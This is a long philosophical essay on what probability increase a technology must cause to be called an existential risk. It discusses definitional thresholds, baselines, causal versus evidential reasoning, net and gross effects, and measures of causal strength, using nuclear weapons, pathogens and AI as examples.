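# How Much a Technology Must Raise the Chance of Catastrophe to Count as an Existential Risk

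## What it means to call a technology an existential risk

An existential risk is, roughly, a risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), and people now apply it to nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, fossil fuels and advanced artificial intelligence. Much of the debate over these technologies is about how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. Far less has been written on the prior question of how much a technology must raise the chance of catastrophe to count as an existential risk.

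Suppose Marta and Joel both think there is a 1% chance that engineered pathogens will lead to human extinction in the next hundred years. Marta calls engineered pathogens an existential risk because she finds even a 1% chance of everyone dying frightening. Joel doesn't, because he thinks humanity will very probably survive, and he reserves the phrase for things that make survival doubtful. They disagree about how large a chance the phrase requires, so no discovery in virology would settle the matter. Unless someone asks for their numbers, they may well think they disagree about pathogens.

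### The definitions

In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He arrived at this by sorting risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal, depending on whether the victims could recover). A car theft is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom says probability can be superimposed as a third dimension, but it plays no part in this classification, so a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction belongs in the same category as a one-in-two chance.

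Most later writers quote the definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013), which applies the term to any risk that "threatens" to bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end, or to destroy, drastically and for good, its potential for "desirable future development". The grid is finer than the earlier one, and its existential corner now includes "crushing" harms that reach all or almost all future generations, but probability is again a separate variable. *The Precipice* (Ord 2020) shortens the wording to risks that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", by which Ord means extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, or a dystopia with no way out. His bar is how bad the outcome would be, and he sets aside risks that "fall short of this bar", such as a new dark age that is terrible but temporary.

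The later definitions therefore depend on the verb "threatens", which doesn't specify how probable the harm must be. A storm threatens a town if it might hit it, but whether a 2% chance of landfall is enough depends on taste, or on what the mayor has to decide.

An existential catastrophe is an event, either extinction or another permanent loss, and an existential risk is the chance of that event. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) and *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) both draw this distinction, but people often blur it. When Ord himself explained the phrase "existential risk" for *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, a University of Oxford article for alumni, he described the outcome (everyone dies, or civilisation collapses beyond recovery) and left out the chance.

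The blur is usually harmless, but Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* gives a published case where it is not. Millett and Snyder-Beattie modelled pandemics that might start in laboratories, and wrote that each had a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Beard and colleagues pointed out that this could mean either that one such pandemic in ten thousand ends in extinction, or that one in ten thousand carries some risk of extinction. They dismissed the second reading as implausible because any global pandemic surely carries some risk of extinction, however small. They were surely right about what the modellers meant, but their reason assumes that any chance of extinction is enough to make something an existential risk, and Joel would not accept that.

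### Four uses of "risk"

The word "risk" is itself ambiguous. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes four uses of it, which match the first four on a longer list in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004).

"Risk" can mean an unwanted event that may or may not happen, as when doctors call lung cancer one of the major risks of smoking. It can also mean the cause of such an event, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example that smoking is the most important health risk in industrialised countries. A third meaning is the event's probability. Kasirzadeh imagines a language model whose risk of giving false information is about 5%. A fourth is the expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss. If a medical chatbot gives wrong advice in 1% of consultations and the average liability claim is $500,000, the risk in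 this sense is $5,000 per consultation.

"Nuclear weapons are an existential risk" does not clearly fit any of the four uses. Nuclear weapons are not an event, though a nuclear war is, and they are not a probability, though one can ask what probability of catastrophe they bring. The grammar fits the causal use best, and Kasirzadeh adopts that use for AI, "for illustrative purposes", leaving the probabilistic and statistical uses to be investigated elsewhere. But it takes very little to be a cause of something that *may* happen, since in this sense a match is a cause of the burning of any city it might conceivably burn.

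A speaker who says that a nuclear war could kill everyone is describing a possible event. When the speaker concludes from this that nuclear weapons are an existential risk, the claim is now about a cause, and the audience comes away believing that extinction by nuclear war is fairly likely, although nobody has defended that probability. Vold and Harris (2021) are more careful in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, which calls the world's nuclear arsenals a clear global catastrophic risk but adds that experts give a relatively low probability to human extinction from nuclear war.

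Even the founding papers switch between these uses. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that our species is introducing new kinds of existential risk (causes), reported that people who have studied the matter typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20% (a probability), and listed human extinction and permanent stagnation as classes of existential risk (events). An attentive reader can tell which sense he means from a percentage sign or a neighbouring noun, but the bare sentence "T is an existential risk", for some technology T, contains no such clue.

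Defining existential risk by expected loss at least gives us a quantity, but the potential losses are so large that nearly every technology would qualify. Bostrom's most conservative estimate is that the Earth could support 10^16 future human lives of normal length. Raising the chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^−8, would therefore mean an expected loss of 100 million lives. This calculation assumes that future lives count as much as present ones and that their value adds up, and many philosophers reject at least one of these assumptions. But for anyone who accepts both, a technology with a chance of extinction a million times smaller than the one Marta and Joel agree on still has an expected loss greater than the death toll of any war in history. That may be a good reason to worry about very small chances, but it hardly helps us decide which technologies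 to call existential risks.

### Two thresholds

Calling a technology an existential risk involves two thresholds that are easy to confuse. The severity threshold is how bad an outcome must be to count as an existential catastrophe. The causal threshold, written θ (theta) from here on, is how much a technology must raise the chance of existential catastrophe for people to call it an existential risk. A pandemic that is very likely to come and will kill a tenth of humanity, after which the world recovers, is probable enough to meet any causal threshold but not severe enough to be an existential catastrophe. A physics experiment with a one-in-a-trillion chance of destroying the planet meets the severity threshold but is too unlikely to meet the causal one.

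Cotton-Barratt and Ord show why extinction alone is too narrow a test of severity. In their example, a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth, uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible, and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops agriculture and kills everyone. A definition that counts only extinction would make the eruption the catastrophe, even though most of the loss came with the regime. They then change the example so that humanity has a slight chance of escape. This creates a problem for Bostrom's definition, which requires the loss to be permanent. It seems wrong to deny that the takeover is an existential catastrophe, but odd to have called it one if people later get free. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define existential catastrophe by the loss of expected value.

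Definitions of existential catastrophe differ on how much of humanity's potential must be lost. Ord writes, "I leave the thresholds vague", in a passage that Convergence Analysis quote, and adds that the greater part of our potential must be gone. Convergence Analysis would put "the vast majority" in the definition itself and classify smaller permanent losses separately. Greaves comes closest to giving a number. In her formulas, an event qualifies if it removes more than a fraction α of the expected value of humanity's future. She suggests 90% for α but allows that 50% would also be reasonable. She accepts this vagueness because the ordinary concept is also vague about how much must be lost.

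These works contain nothing comparable for θ, but some of their remarks suggest values for it. The clearest is in Bostrom's 2002 paper. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because he requires only "some subjective probability" of disaster, given what people knew at the time. Read literally, this rule sets θ at zero. Bostrom also applies it to nuclear war, which he counts as an existential risk because we cannot be sure it would not exterminate humankind.

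The same paper does not consistently use a threshold of zero, however. Bostrom leaves supervolcanoes, gamma-ray bursts, solar flares and the loss of biodiversity off his list of sudden extinction scenarios because they seem "too unlikely" to cause a global terminal disaster. He also states flatly that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan is not an existential risk, though he presumably could not be sure that it would not lead to one. The list can be read as a guide to where attention should go rather than a definition of the term, and Bostrom does elsewhere call mistaken collective suicide an existential risk with an extremely slight probability. On that reading, only the list has a minimum probability, which Bostrom does not state. That minimum is still the one that matters for people who call a technology an existential risk, because they are generally trying to direct attention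 to it.

Other authors do not say how much a technology must raise the chance of catastrophe to count as an existential risk. Vold and Harris ask how far AI can play a "sine qua non role" in existential catastrophes, meaning that the outcome would not have happened without it, but they explicitly decline to assign probabilities. The main argument they reconstruct concludes only that it is *possible* to build AI systems that pose an existential threat, so accepting every premise still gives no figure for how much AI raises the chance of catastrophe. Kasirzadeh argues that smaller harms from AI could build up past "critical thresholds" until society can no longer recover from a shock. Kasirzadeh lists in a footnote what setting these thresholds would require (risk assessment, historical precedent, expert consensus, continual monitoring) but leaves their values for another occasion.

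Greaves considers what it takes for an event to "bring about" the loss of humanity's future. Suppose I help somebody across the road, which changes who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later one of the resulting people founds a permanent world dictatorship. Greaves thinks it a little strange to call my help an existential catastrophe, and considers requiring that the causal chain be predictable, or robust to small changes in the starting conditions. This would exclude freak chains of events, but it doesn't settle how to classify a technology that has a 1% chance of causing disaster in a way we can easily understand.

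### A working formula

With the two thresholds apart, one can write the claim down. Fix a severity threshold first, since a stricter one leaves fewer outcomes to count and so lowers every probability that follows. Then:

> T is an existential risk if p1 − p0 > θ over a stated horizon.

Here p1, the risk with the technology, is the chance of existential catastrophe if T is present, and p0, the baseline, is the chance in the comparison situation. The risk increase is p1 minus p0, in percentage points. The horizon is the period both chances cover, often a century. For slow disasters, it matters which event must fall within that period. Ord uses the point of no return in his own estimates, so warming that becomes unstoppable in 2090 and ends civilisation in 2300 belongs to this century.

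The formula is an expository device for showing where two people disagree. Bostrom, Ord and Greaves do not propose it, and hardly anyone who calls a technology an existential risk has consciously worked it out. Suppose Marta and Joel both put the total chance of existential catastrophe this century at 6% with engineered pathogens and 5% without them, an increase of one percentage point. They disagree only about θ, which Marta sets at a tenth of a point and Joel at five points, so Marta counts engineered pathogens as an existential risk and Joel does not.

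The probabilities in a claim about existential risk cannot be long-run frequencies, because humanity cannot run repeated trials. In *The Precipice*, Ord takes them to be the degrees of confidence that the best available evidence supports. Bostrom makes much the same point with the example of a cave, which is unsafe to enter if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it, even if it turns out to be empty. A technology can therefore stop being an existential risk when a calculation changes the evidence, as happened with the concern that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

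Calculations can also be wrong, which limits how low θ can be set in practice. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing disaster. Suppose also that one such analysis in a thousand is seriously flawed, and that the chance of disaster in those cases is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. If θ were one in a billion, an analysis of that quality could not show that the experiment's risk was below the threshold.

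The formula leaves four things open. The first is the baseline, since p0 might describe a world in which nobody ever invented the technology or one that has it under better control, and the two can give very different answers. The second is whether to measure the increase in risk as a ratio or a difference. A rise from 0.01% to 0.02% doubles the risk but adds only a hundredth of a percentage point, so the two measures can rank technologies differently. The third is how to treat joint causes. If a catastrophe needs both an AI system that can design a virus and a laboratory that can make it, removing either one prevents the catastrophe, so the subtraction attributes all of its risk to each. The fourth is the value of θ, and Marta and Joel have not yet heard a reason to prefer 0.1 percentage points to 5.

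## What the risk is compared with

Suppose there is a 3% chance of existential catastrophe this century if a technology, T, arrives as expected. How much T raises the risk depends on what would happen instead, because part of the 3% might remain without T. Say the chance is 1% if nobody ever builds T, 2.5% if people build it ten years later, and 1.5% if they build it on time but with strong safeguards. Then T raises the risk by 2 percentage points compared with never existing, by 0.5 points compared with arriving ten years later, and by 1.5 points compared with arriving on time with strong safeguards. Given these probabilities, someone who sets the threshold θ at one percentage point would call T an existential risk if the alternative is a permanent ban, but not if the alternative is a ten-year delay.

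The right baseline depends on the decision. A parliament that can ban T permanently should use the 2-point figure, while an agency that can only delay its approval should use the 0.5-point figure. The figure for delay also depends on the time horizon. If T is most dangerous in the first decades after it arrives, delaying it pushes some of the danger past the end of the century, so a catastrophe in 2105 counts as avoided.

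The answer changes again for a single developer. Suppose a company is about to build T, and a rival would build it a few months later if the company held back. If the rival is equally careful, the chance of catastrophe is 3% either way, and the company adds nothing to it. If the rival is careless enough to make the chance 3.2%, the company lowers the risk by going first. This may be a good defence of the company, but it is no evidence that T is safe. Both companies could truthfully say that they add nothing, even though T adds 2 points compared with a world where neither builds it. The defence also depends on the rival going ahead regardless, which it might not do if the company's restraint made an agreement possible.

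Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how much disease a risk factor causes. *Burden of disease from inadequate water, sanitation and hygiene* lists four common baselines. The theoretical minimum is the exposure with the lowest risk, whether or not anyone can attain it. The plausible minimum is one we can imagine, even if it is unlikely any time soon, and the feasible minimum is one that some population has already reached. The cost-effective minimum takes into account the cost of reducing exposure. For diarrhoea, the study uses the plausible minimum, a world in which everyone boils and filters their drinking water, washes their hands with soap, and lives in a community where more than 75% of people have basic sanitation.

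The theoretical minimum is often zero, but not always. *Distribution of Major Health Risks* compares smoking with no smoking, but it can't use zero as the baseline for cholesterol because nobody can live without any. Greenhouse gases are similar, since an Earth without them would freeze. A claim about fossil fuels therefore needs another baseline, such as the pre-industrial atmosphere or the one we would have if emissions stopped next year.

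Even a world without dangerous technology has some risk. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) gives a rough upper limit for the natural part of it. Humanity has survived the past hundred centuries, during which nature has not changed much. If something has not happened in n trials, Laplace's rule of succession puts its chance in the next trial at 1/(n + 2). With 100 centuries as the trials, that is 1/102, or about 1% per century. The paper calls this calculation naive. A baseline that leaves out only T could be much higher, because it includes every other dangerous technology.

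### Causing danger and being a sign of it

Even with the baseline settled, there are two ways to calculate the chance of catastrophe with and without T, and they can give very different answers. Suppose we think we are equally likely to live in a careful world or a reckless one. A careful world has a 20% chance of building T, and a reckless one has an 80% chance. In a careful world, the chance of catastrophe is 1% without T and 2% with it. In a reckless world, it is 5% without T and 6% with it, so T adds one percentage point in either world.

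Now suppose we learn only that somebody has built T. Our world is then probably reckless, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 2% = 5.2%. Had we learned that nobody built it, the chance would be 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%. The difference is 3.4 percentage points, but T causes only one of those points. The other 2.4 arise because a world where somebody builds T is more likely to have been reckless already.

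The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) illustrates this with a barometer. Falling air pressure lowers the mercury and also brings a storm, so a storm is more likely when the mercury is low, but nobody can prevent storms by propping up the mercury. Updating on what we learn is called conditioning. To find out what T does, we have to ask about intervening, which means supposing that somebody introduces or withholds T while the background stays as it was. The encyclopedia describes a rule from the philosopher Dupré that does this by averaging over the possible backgrounds, B, according to how likely each one was to begin with:

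> Σ P(E | T, B) P(B) − Σ P(E | not-T, B) P(B)

The risk a technology adds is the chance of existential catastrophe with the technology minus the chance without it, with background conditions kept as similar as possible. If the chance is 4% with the technology and 3% without it, the technology adds one percentage point. Randomised trials also aim to compare like with like, using random assignment to give the treated and untreated groups similar backgrounds.

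Conditioning can also make a dangerous technology look safe. Suppose only well-run societies can build T, so that the careful world has the 80% chance of building it and the reckless world the 20% chance. The chance of catastrophe is then 2.8% given T and 4.2% without it, even though T still adds one percentage point to the risk in each world. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. In the encyclopedia's example, smokers get less lung cancer overall than nonsmokers because smokers mostly live in the country, and city air causes even more lung cancer than smoking does.

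However, the comparison should not hold T's own effects fixed. Smoking causes cancer partly by putting tar in the lungs, so comparing only people with equal amounts of tar would miss that part of the harm. Likewise, if T starts an arms race that makes governments reckless, the risk increase should include the danger from that recklessness. Two people who agree on every correlation may still disagree about how much danger T causes, because one thinks T caused the recklessness and the other thinks the recklessness came first.

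### Secret lock-in

Philosophers have several ways of making "intervening" precise. Greaves compares some of them using a case she calls "Secret lock-in". In it, a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for nearly everyone. A resistance forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime in their lifetimes. But powerful AI has made the regime permanent, and only its inner circle knows this. Then the public finds out. It seems natural to say that the existential catastrophe happened when the dictators took over, and that the discovery, which Greaves calls D, only revealed it.

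With α again standing for the fraction of expected value that must be lost, her test for D is

> EV(p) − EV(p*) > α [EV(p) − EV(pₓ)]

EV(p) is the expected value of the future under the probabilities p that people's evidence supports before the discovery. We get p* by revising p to suppose that D happens, and pₓ by revising p to suppose that humanity goes extinct at once and painlessly. Whether D passes the test depends on how we revise p.

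To condition on D, we discard every possible world in which D doesn't happen and scale up the probabilities of the others until they add up to one. A world w in which D happens ends up with probability p(w)/p(D). Suppose people at first think there is a 10% chance that the regime is permanent. Suppose also that they would find convincing evidence of permanence in half the worlds where it is permanent and in 1% of the worlds where it isn't. Conditioning on D then raises the probability of permanence from 10% to about 85%. The expected value of the future falls drastically, so the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe.

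Greaves would rather say that D is evidence of a catastrophe, and counterfactual imaging allows her to. For each world v in which D doesn't happen, we ask what would follow if it did, and move v's probability to the worlds that might result. Worlds in which D already happens keep theirs. In symbols,

> p_D(w) = Σ p(v) × c(v, w)

where the sum runs over all worlds v, and c(v, w) is the chance that w would come about if D happened in v. The reasoning must run forwards from D. We may not argue that the regime must have been permanent all along for people to have found the evidence. A world with a fragile regime therefore passes its probability to worlds where the regime is still fragile and the evidence is misleading. Permanence stays at 10%, and the discovery is no catastrophe.

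The same choice arises in Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone, or take it along with a second box that holds a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both. Taking only the closed box is excellent evidence that the million is there, but doesn't cause it to be there, so conditioning favours taking one box while counterfactual imaging favours taking both. According to *Supposition and Choice*, the two main versions of decision theory disagree only about which method of revision to use.

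Greaves also considers replacing evidence with objective chance. On this approach, an existential catastrophe occurs between two times if the expected value of the future, calculated from the chances at each time, falls by more than α of what was at stake:

> EV(chances at t1) − EV(chances at t2) > α × (value at stake at t1)

The takeover passes the test because it makes recovery almost impossible, whether or not anyone knows it. The discovery doesn't change the chance of recovery. The chances in this test can't be those of fundamental physics, because in a deterministic universe whatever happens has a chance of 1 from the start. Greaves has in mind the chances we use when we describe the world at a larger scale, as when President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". But we might get different chances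 from psychology, political science and folk wisdom, and it isn't obvious which should count. For that reason Greaves tentatively prefers evidence and imaging.

Greaves notes that the choice makes little practical difference in Secret lock-in, because counting the discovery as a catastrophe wouldn't lead anyone to misuse resources. It can matter much more for technologies. A government that read the 3.4 points in the earlier example as T's effect would expect a ban to lower the chance of catastrophe by more than three times as much as it really would. Greaves's method was made for events, but it also works for technologies. We calculate p1 by imaging on the presence of T and p0 by imaging on its absence. Someone who only wants to forecast a catastrophe, and has no say over T, should still condition on T's existence.

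One difficulty she raises affects every technology we already have. If everyone has known about a permanent dictatorship since 2010, supposing in 2023 that it took over changes no probabilities, so the takeover no longer seems to qualify as a catastrophe. She suggests using the probabilities from before the takeover. We also already know that nuclear weapons exist, so p1 is today's chance of catastrophe, but p0, the chance without them, is harder to determine. Conditioning on their absence doesn't give a useful p0, because the only worlds that fit our evidence and contain no nuclear weapons are ones with an enormous hoax. Imaging can give a useful p0, but only if we specify how the weapons come to be absent.

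### Taking the technology away

In an online debate about climate change, one participant suggested estimating its contribution to existential risk by imagining the present world with climate change perfectly solved and seeing how far the risk falls. In his made-up example it falls by ten points, one from heating so severe that society stops functioning and nine from international tensions that lead to nuclear war. This test attributes all ten to climate change. Another participant thought the example was about the cooling that follows a nuclear war, and objected that only some kind of weather magic could have this effect. They agreed once it was clear that the test removes global warming, and with it the refugee crises that might set states against each other.

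That misunderstanding about what to remove was easy to clear up, but it is harder to say how to remove it. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, discuss Hernán and Taubman's argument that the number of deaths caused by obesity is ill defined, because the effect on mortality depends on how people lose the weight. For example, exercise might prevent 100,000 deaths a year among obese people, diet 50,000, both together 120,000, and liposuction none.

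Nuclear weapons present the same difficulty, because the world could be without them in several ways and there is no reason to expect the same p0 in each. If every warhead vanished tonight, the designs and factories would remain, and states might race to rearm in a panic. If the knowledge vanished too, there would be no such race, but also no nuclear deterrent against a large conventional war. A disarmament treaty that took thirty years to carry out would require so much trust between governments that other dangers would probably fall too. If nobody had ever invented the bomb, we would have to guess at the whole history of the world since 1945 to estimate p0.

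Some removals are also more than any policy can achieve. *Potential health gains and health losses in eleven EU countries* points out that a government can turn a smoker into a former smoker but never into someone who has never smoked, so past smoking goes on causing disease for years. Similarly, after nuclear disarmament, people would still know how to make the weapons. The effect also depends on how much is removed. *Studying asphyxiation in the lab*, a paper on how experiments help establish causes of death, explains that a factor may make a difference over one range of values and none over another. Halving an arsenal of ten thousand warheads might hardly change the chance of extinction, even if abolishing the arsenal would reduce it.

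Vandenbroucke and his co-authors nevertheless think that Hernán and Taubman ask for too much. "Exercise" is no more precise than "losing weight", since boxing and running may affect mortality differently, as may sprinting 100 metres and sprinting 200. If every causal question had to wait for a perfectly specified intervention, we could never ask one. Sometimes the details also hardly matter. Drugs lower blood pressure in several different ways, and by and large patients benefit whichever one they take. Vandenbroucke and his co-authors also distinguish specifying a change from being able to make it, since we can say what would have happened without an earthquake even though we can't stop one.

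Their critics replied that the requirement had only ever been that interventions be well defined, not that anyone be able to carry them out. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) responded in *Authors’ Reply to* by asking what makes an intervention well defined, and complained that the approach they were criticising leaves this entirely unclear.

The blood pressure example suggests that, for existential risk, the removal test is precise enough if every reasonable way of removing the technology puts the risk increase on the same side of θ. If θ is one percentage point, and disarmament by treaty and disarmament by magic would both lower the risk by three to five points, nobody has to choose between them. But if one would lower the risk by three points and the other would raise it, "the risk from nuclear weapons" has no single value, and the speaker needs to say which removal she means.

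### Net and gross effects

Taking away a technology also takes away any protection it gave. Critch and Krueger think AI could cause human extinction, but they argue that safe and powerful AI could automate many measures for preventing other catastrophes. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, describe how even limited AI could add to other dangers, for instance by feeding an arms race that makes it harder for states to cooperate. They also say that AI could do a great deal to help with existential risks, and they leave the net effect for others to assess. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, say that AI that speeds up AI research could make later systems harder to control or could improve the tools for testing and defending against them, so the net effect "cannot be assumed in advance".

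Suppose that without advanced AI, all other dangers add up to a 4% chance of existential catastrophe this century. With AI, that chance falls to 2%, but AI itself adds a 1% chance of catastrophe. AI's net effect is to lower the total risk by one point, from 4% to 3%, while its gross effect is to add one point of new risk. If that new danger came about, AI would have caused an existential catastrophe, even though building it had improved humanity's chances.

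Contraceptive pills are a well-known medical parallel. They can cause blood clots, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can cause clots too. A woman might reduce her overall risk of a clot by taking the pill and still get one because of it. Hitchcock (2003) discusses this case in *Of humean bondage* and argues that philosophers should stop looking for *the* causal relation, because events are connected in many different ways.

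The formula p1 − p0 > θ gives the net reading when the baseline is a world without AI. On that reading, AI is not an existential risk in this example, however small θ is. On the gross reading, AI is an existential risk for anyone whose θ is below one percentage point. The same formula gives the gross figure if the baseline is a world with AI's benefits but not its dangers, where the risk is 2%. Such a world may be impossible to achieve if the same abilities both protect and endanger us.

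The net reading is useful for deciding whether to build AI at all, and the gross reading for deciding how much to spend on making it safe, but both are awkward as labels. A net label can change when nothing about AI has changed. Suppose other dangers came to only 1%, and AI again halved them while adding 1% of its own. The total would rise from 1% to 1.5%, so AI would become an existential risk because the rest of the world had become safer. A gross label, with a low enough θ, would apply to a vaccine laboratory that prevents ten pandemics for every one it starts. Someone who says "AI is an existential risk" and someone who replies "no, AI will protect us from existential risks" may therefore agree on all the probabilities and differ only in which reading they use.

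### What an estimate has to state

Sienicki and Sienicki's paper, published in October 2026, traces how a failure involving AI might spread until humanity suffers a permanent loss, and which barriers would have to fail along the way. It gives no probability of this happening, but sets out what anyone who does give one should state. Sienicki and Sienicki say a single figure for extinction can be informative if its time horizon, deployment assumptions, evidence and endpoint are clear. Otherwise, two estimates may differ only because they are about different circumstances, or because one assumes better safeguards, less misuse or a stronger recovery.

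The choice of endpoint alone can make a large difference. The paper distinguishes human extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have no real influence over the future. These outcomes can overlap, so their estimates can't simply be added together. Failure to recover by a certain date also doesn't prove that a loss is permanent, so a forecaster who has only estimated the chance that civilisation will still be in ruins in 2100 should report that rather than a chance of irreversible collapse.

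To keep track of the possibilities, the paper divides the total risk in two:

> P(E) = P(C)(1 − Q) + P(E and not-C)

C is a civilisation-scale AI catastrophe, and Q is the chance of avoiding every existential endpoint if C happens. The last term covers losses without any such catastrophe, for example through a gradual surrender of control. The equation is true by the rules of probability and does not describe causes, as Sienicki and Sienicki stress. Even if C and E often occur together, showing that C causes E requires a separate argument.

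By the same equation, a safeguard can reduce the risk of permanent loss even if it lowers the chance of recovery after a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 10% chance of C, and one such catastrophe in five ends in permanent loss, so the risk of permanent loss is 2%. A new safeguard prevents mostly the milder catastrophes and cuts the chance of C to 4%. Two in five of the remaining catastrophes end in permanent loss, so that risk falls to 1.6%. Someone who looked only at the chance of recovery after a catastrophe would think the safeguard had made things worse.

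These conditions are enough to specify p1. To calculate the risk increase, we also need p0, with the same horizon and endpoint and an equally clear account of what people do instead. For the technology at the start of this section, a full claim might be: "If companies release T under present law, humanity has a 3% chance of going extinct or permanently losing control of its future by 2100. If they were required to adopt strong safeguards and did so, the chance would be 1.5%."

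## Ways to measure the size of a risk increase

Suppose strong safeguards would cut the chance of catastrophe from 3% to 1.5%. Building T without them adds 1.5 percentage points to the risk. It also doubles the risk, accounts for half of the 3%, and takes away about 1.5% of humanity's chance of survival. All four descriptions are correct, so anyone who sets a threshold θ has to say which measure it uses.

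The working formula uses the difference, p1 − p0. The ratio, p1/p0, called the relative risk in medicine, is how many times larger the risk is with the technology than without it. The attributable share, (p1 − p0)/p1, is the fraction of p1 that would disappear without the technology. The fraction of survival chance lost is (p1 − p0)/(1 − p0), where survival means getting through the period without an existential catastrophe.

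Now let a technology add one percentage point to the risk, first in a world with a baseline of 0.01% and then in a world with a baseline of 10%:

| Measure | Formula | From 0.01% to 1.01% | From 10% to 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | p1 − p0 | 1 point | 1 point |
| Ratio | p1/p0 | 101 | 1.1 |
| Attributable share | (p1 − p0)/p1 | 99% | 9% |
| Fraction of survival chance lost | (p1 − p0)/(1 − p0) | 1.0% | 1.1% |

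The technology accounts for nearly all the risk in the safer world but less than half of it in the more dangerous one. The fraction of the chance of survival that it removes is slightly larger in the more dangerous world, because the chance of survival there is lower to begin with.

### The same technology in a more dangerous world

Suppose we call a technology T an existential risk if it at least doubles the chance of catastrophe, a test that some courts apply to more ordinary harms. If the baseline chance is 0.5% and T adds one percentage point, T triples the risk and counts as an existential risk. Then other people develop a new class of pathogens, and the baseline rises to 5%. T still adds one point, but this now increases the risk by only a fifth, so T no longer counts as an existential risk even though its makers have done nothing to make it safer.

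A test that requires a technology to at least double the risk is easier to pass when the world is safer. If the baseline fell to one in a billion, a technology that added another one in a billion would pass. The result also depends on the order in which technologies arrive. If two technologies each add one percentage point to a baseline of 0.5%, the first triples the risk to 1.5% and passes. The second raises it to 2.5%, which is only about 1.7 times as high, so it fails despite adding the same amount.

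None of this happens if the baseline stays the same, because all four measures then rise and fall together with p1. At a baseline of 1%, adding one percentage point is the same as doubling the risk or having an attributable share of one half. The choice of measure matters when we compare technologies from different periods, or when people disagree about the baseline. Suppose Marta and Joel agree that engineered pathogens add one point, and that an existential risk must at least double the chance of catastrophe. If Marta puts the baseline at 0.5% and Joel puts it at 20%, Marta will count engineered pathogens as an existential risk and Joel won't, even though they disagree only about the chance of catastrophe from other causes.

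### Theories of causal strength

Philosophers, psychologists and statisticians have faced the same choice when measuring how strong a cause is. *Probabilistic Measures of Causal Strength* (Fitelson and Hitchcock, 2011) surveys the main proposals and how they relate. *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength* (Sprenger, 2017) lists seven of them, using the probabilities that would result from intervening on the cause. They include the difference, which Sprenger credits to Ellery Eells; the ratio, credited to David Lewis; and the fraction of survival chance lost, which the psychologist Patricia Cheng called causal power.

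Sprenger treats two measures as equivalent if they always rank causes in the same order. The attributable share equals 1 minus 1/ratio, so it is equivalent to the ratio, and any threshold on one can be converted into a threshold on the other. The remaining measures can rank causes differently. A technology that raises the risk from 0.01% to 0.51% is a stronger cause by the ratio than one that raises it from 10% to 11%, but a weaker one by the difference. Raising the risk from 0% to 10% is a larger difference than raising it from 50% to 59%, but it removes a smaller share of the chance of survival (10% rather than 18%).

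*Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) expresses the difference as sufficiency plus necessity minus one. Sufficiency is the chance of the effect when the cause is present, and necessity is the chance of no effect when the cause is absent. In the safer world of the table, the technology has a sufficiency of 1.01% and a necessity of 99.99%. In the more dangerous world, the figures are 11% and 90%. Both pairs add up to 101%, so the difference is one percentage point in each world.

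Sprenger states conditions that a good measure of causal strength should meet, then proves which measures meet them. One condition concerns outcomes that exclude each other, such as extinction and a permanent dictatorship. If a cause makes both more likely, it should be a stronger cause of "one or the other" than of either alone. If it has no effect on one of them, adding that outcome should not change the cause's strength. Given Sprenger's assumption that causal strength depends on the chances of the effect with and without the cause, only the difference between those chances satisfies this condition.

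The ratio can even fall when we count more of the harm a technology does. Suppose T raises the chance of extinction from 1% to 3% and the chance of permanent dictatorship from 1% to 2%. T triples the risk of existential catastrophe if only extinction counts, but if dictatorship counts too, the risk rises from 2% to 5%, which is only two and a half times as much. The ratio therefore makes T look less dangerous when we include dictatorship, even though T makes dictatorship more likely. The difference, by contrast, rises from two percentage points to three.

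Another of Sprenger's conditions is that causal strengths should multiply along a chain of causes. If T makes a world war 10 percentage points more likely, and such a war makes extinction 5 points more likely, then T adds half a point to the chance of extinction, provided T can't cause extinction in any other way. Again, only the difference in probability, or a measure equivalent to it, meets the condition. But the argument works only for someone who accepts the multiplication rule. Sprenger chose the rule partly because it is simple, and admits that there may be other reasonable ways to combine the links of a chain.

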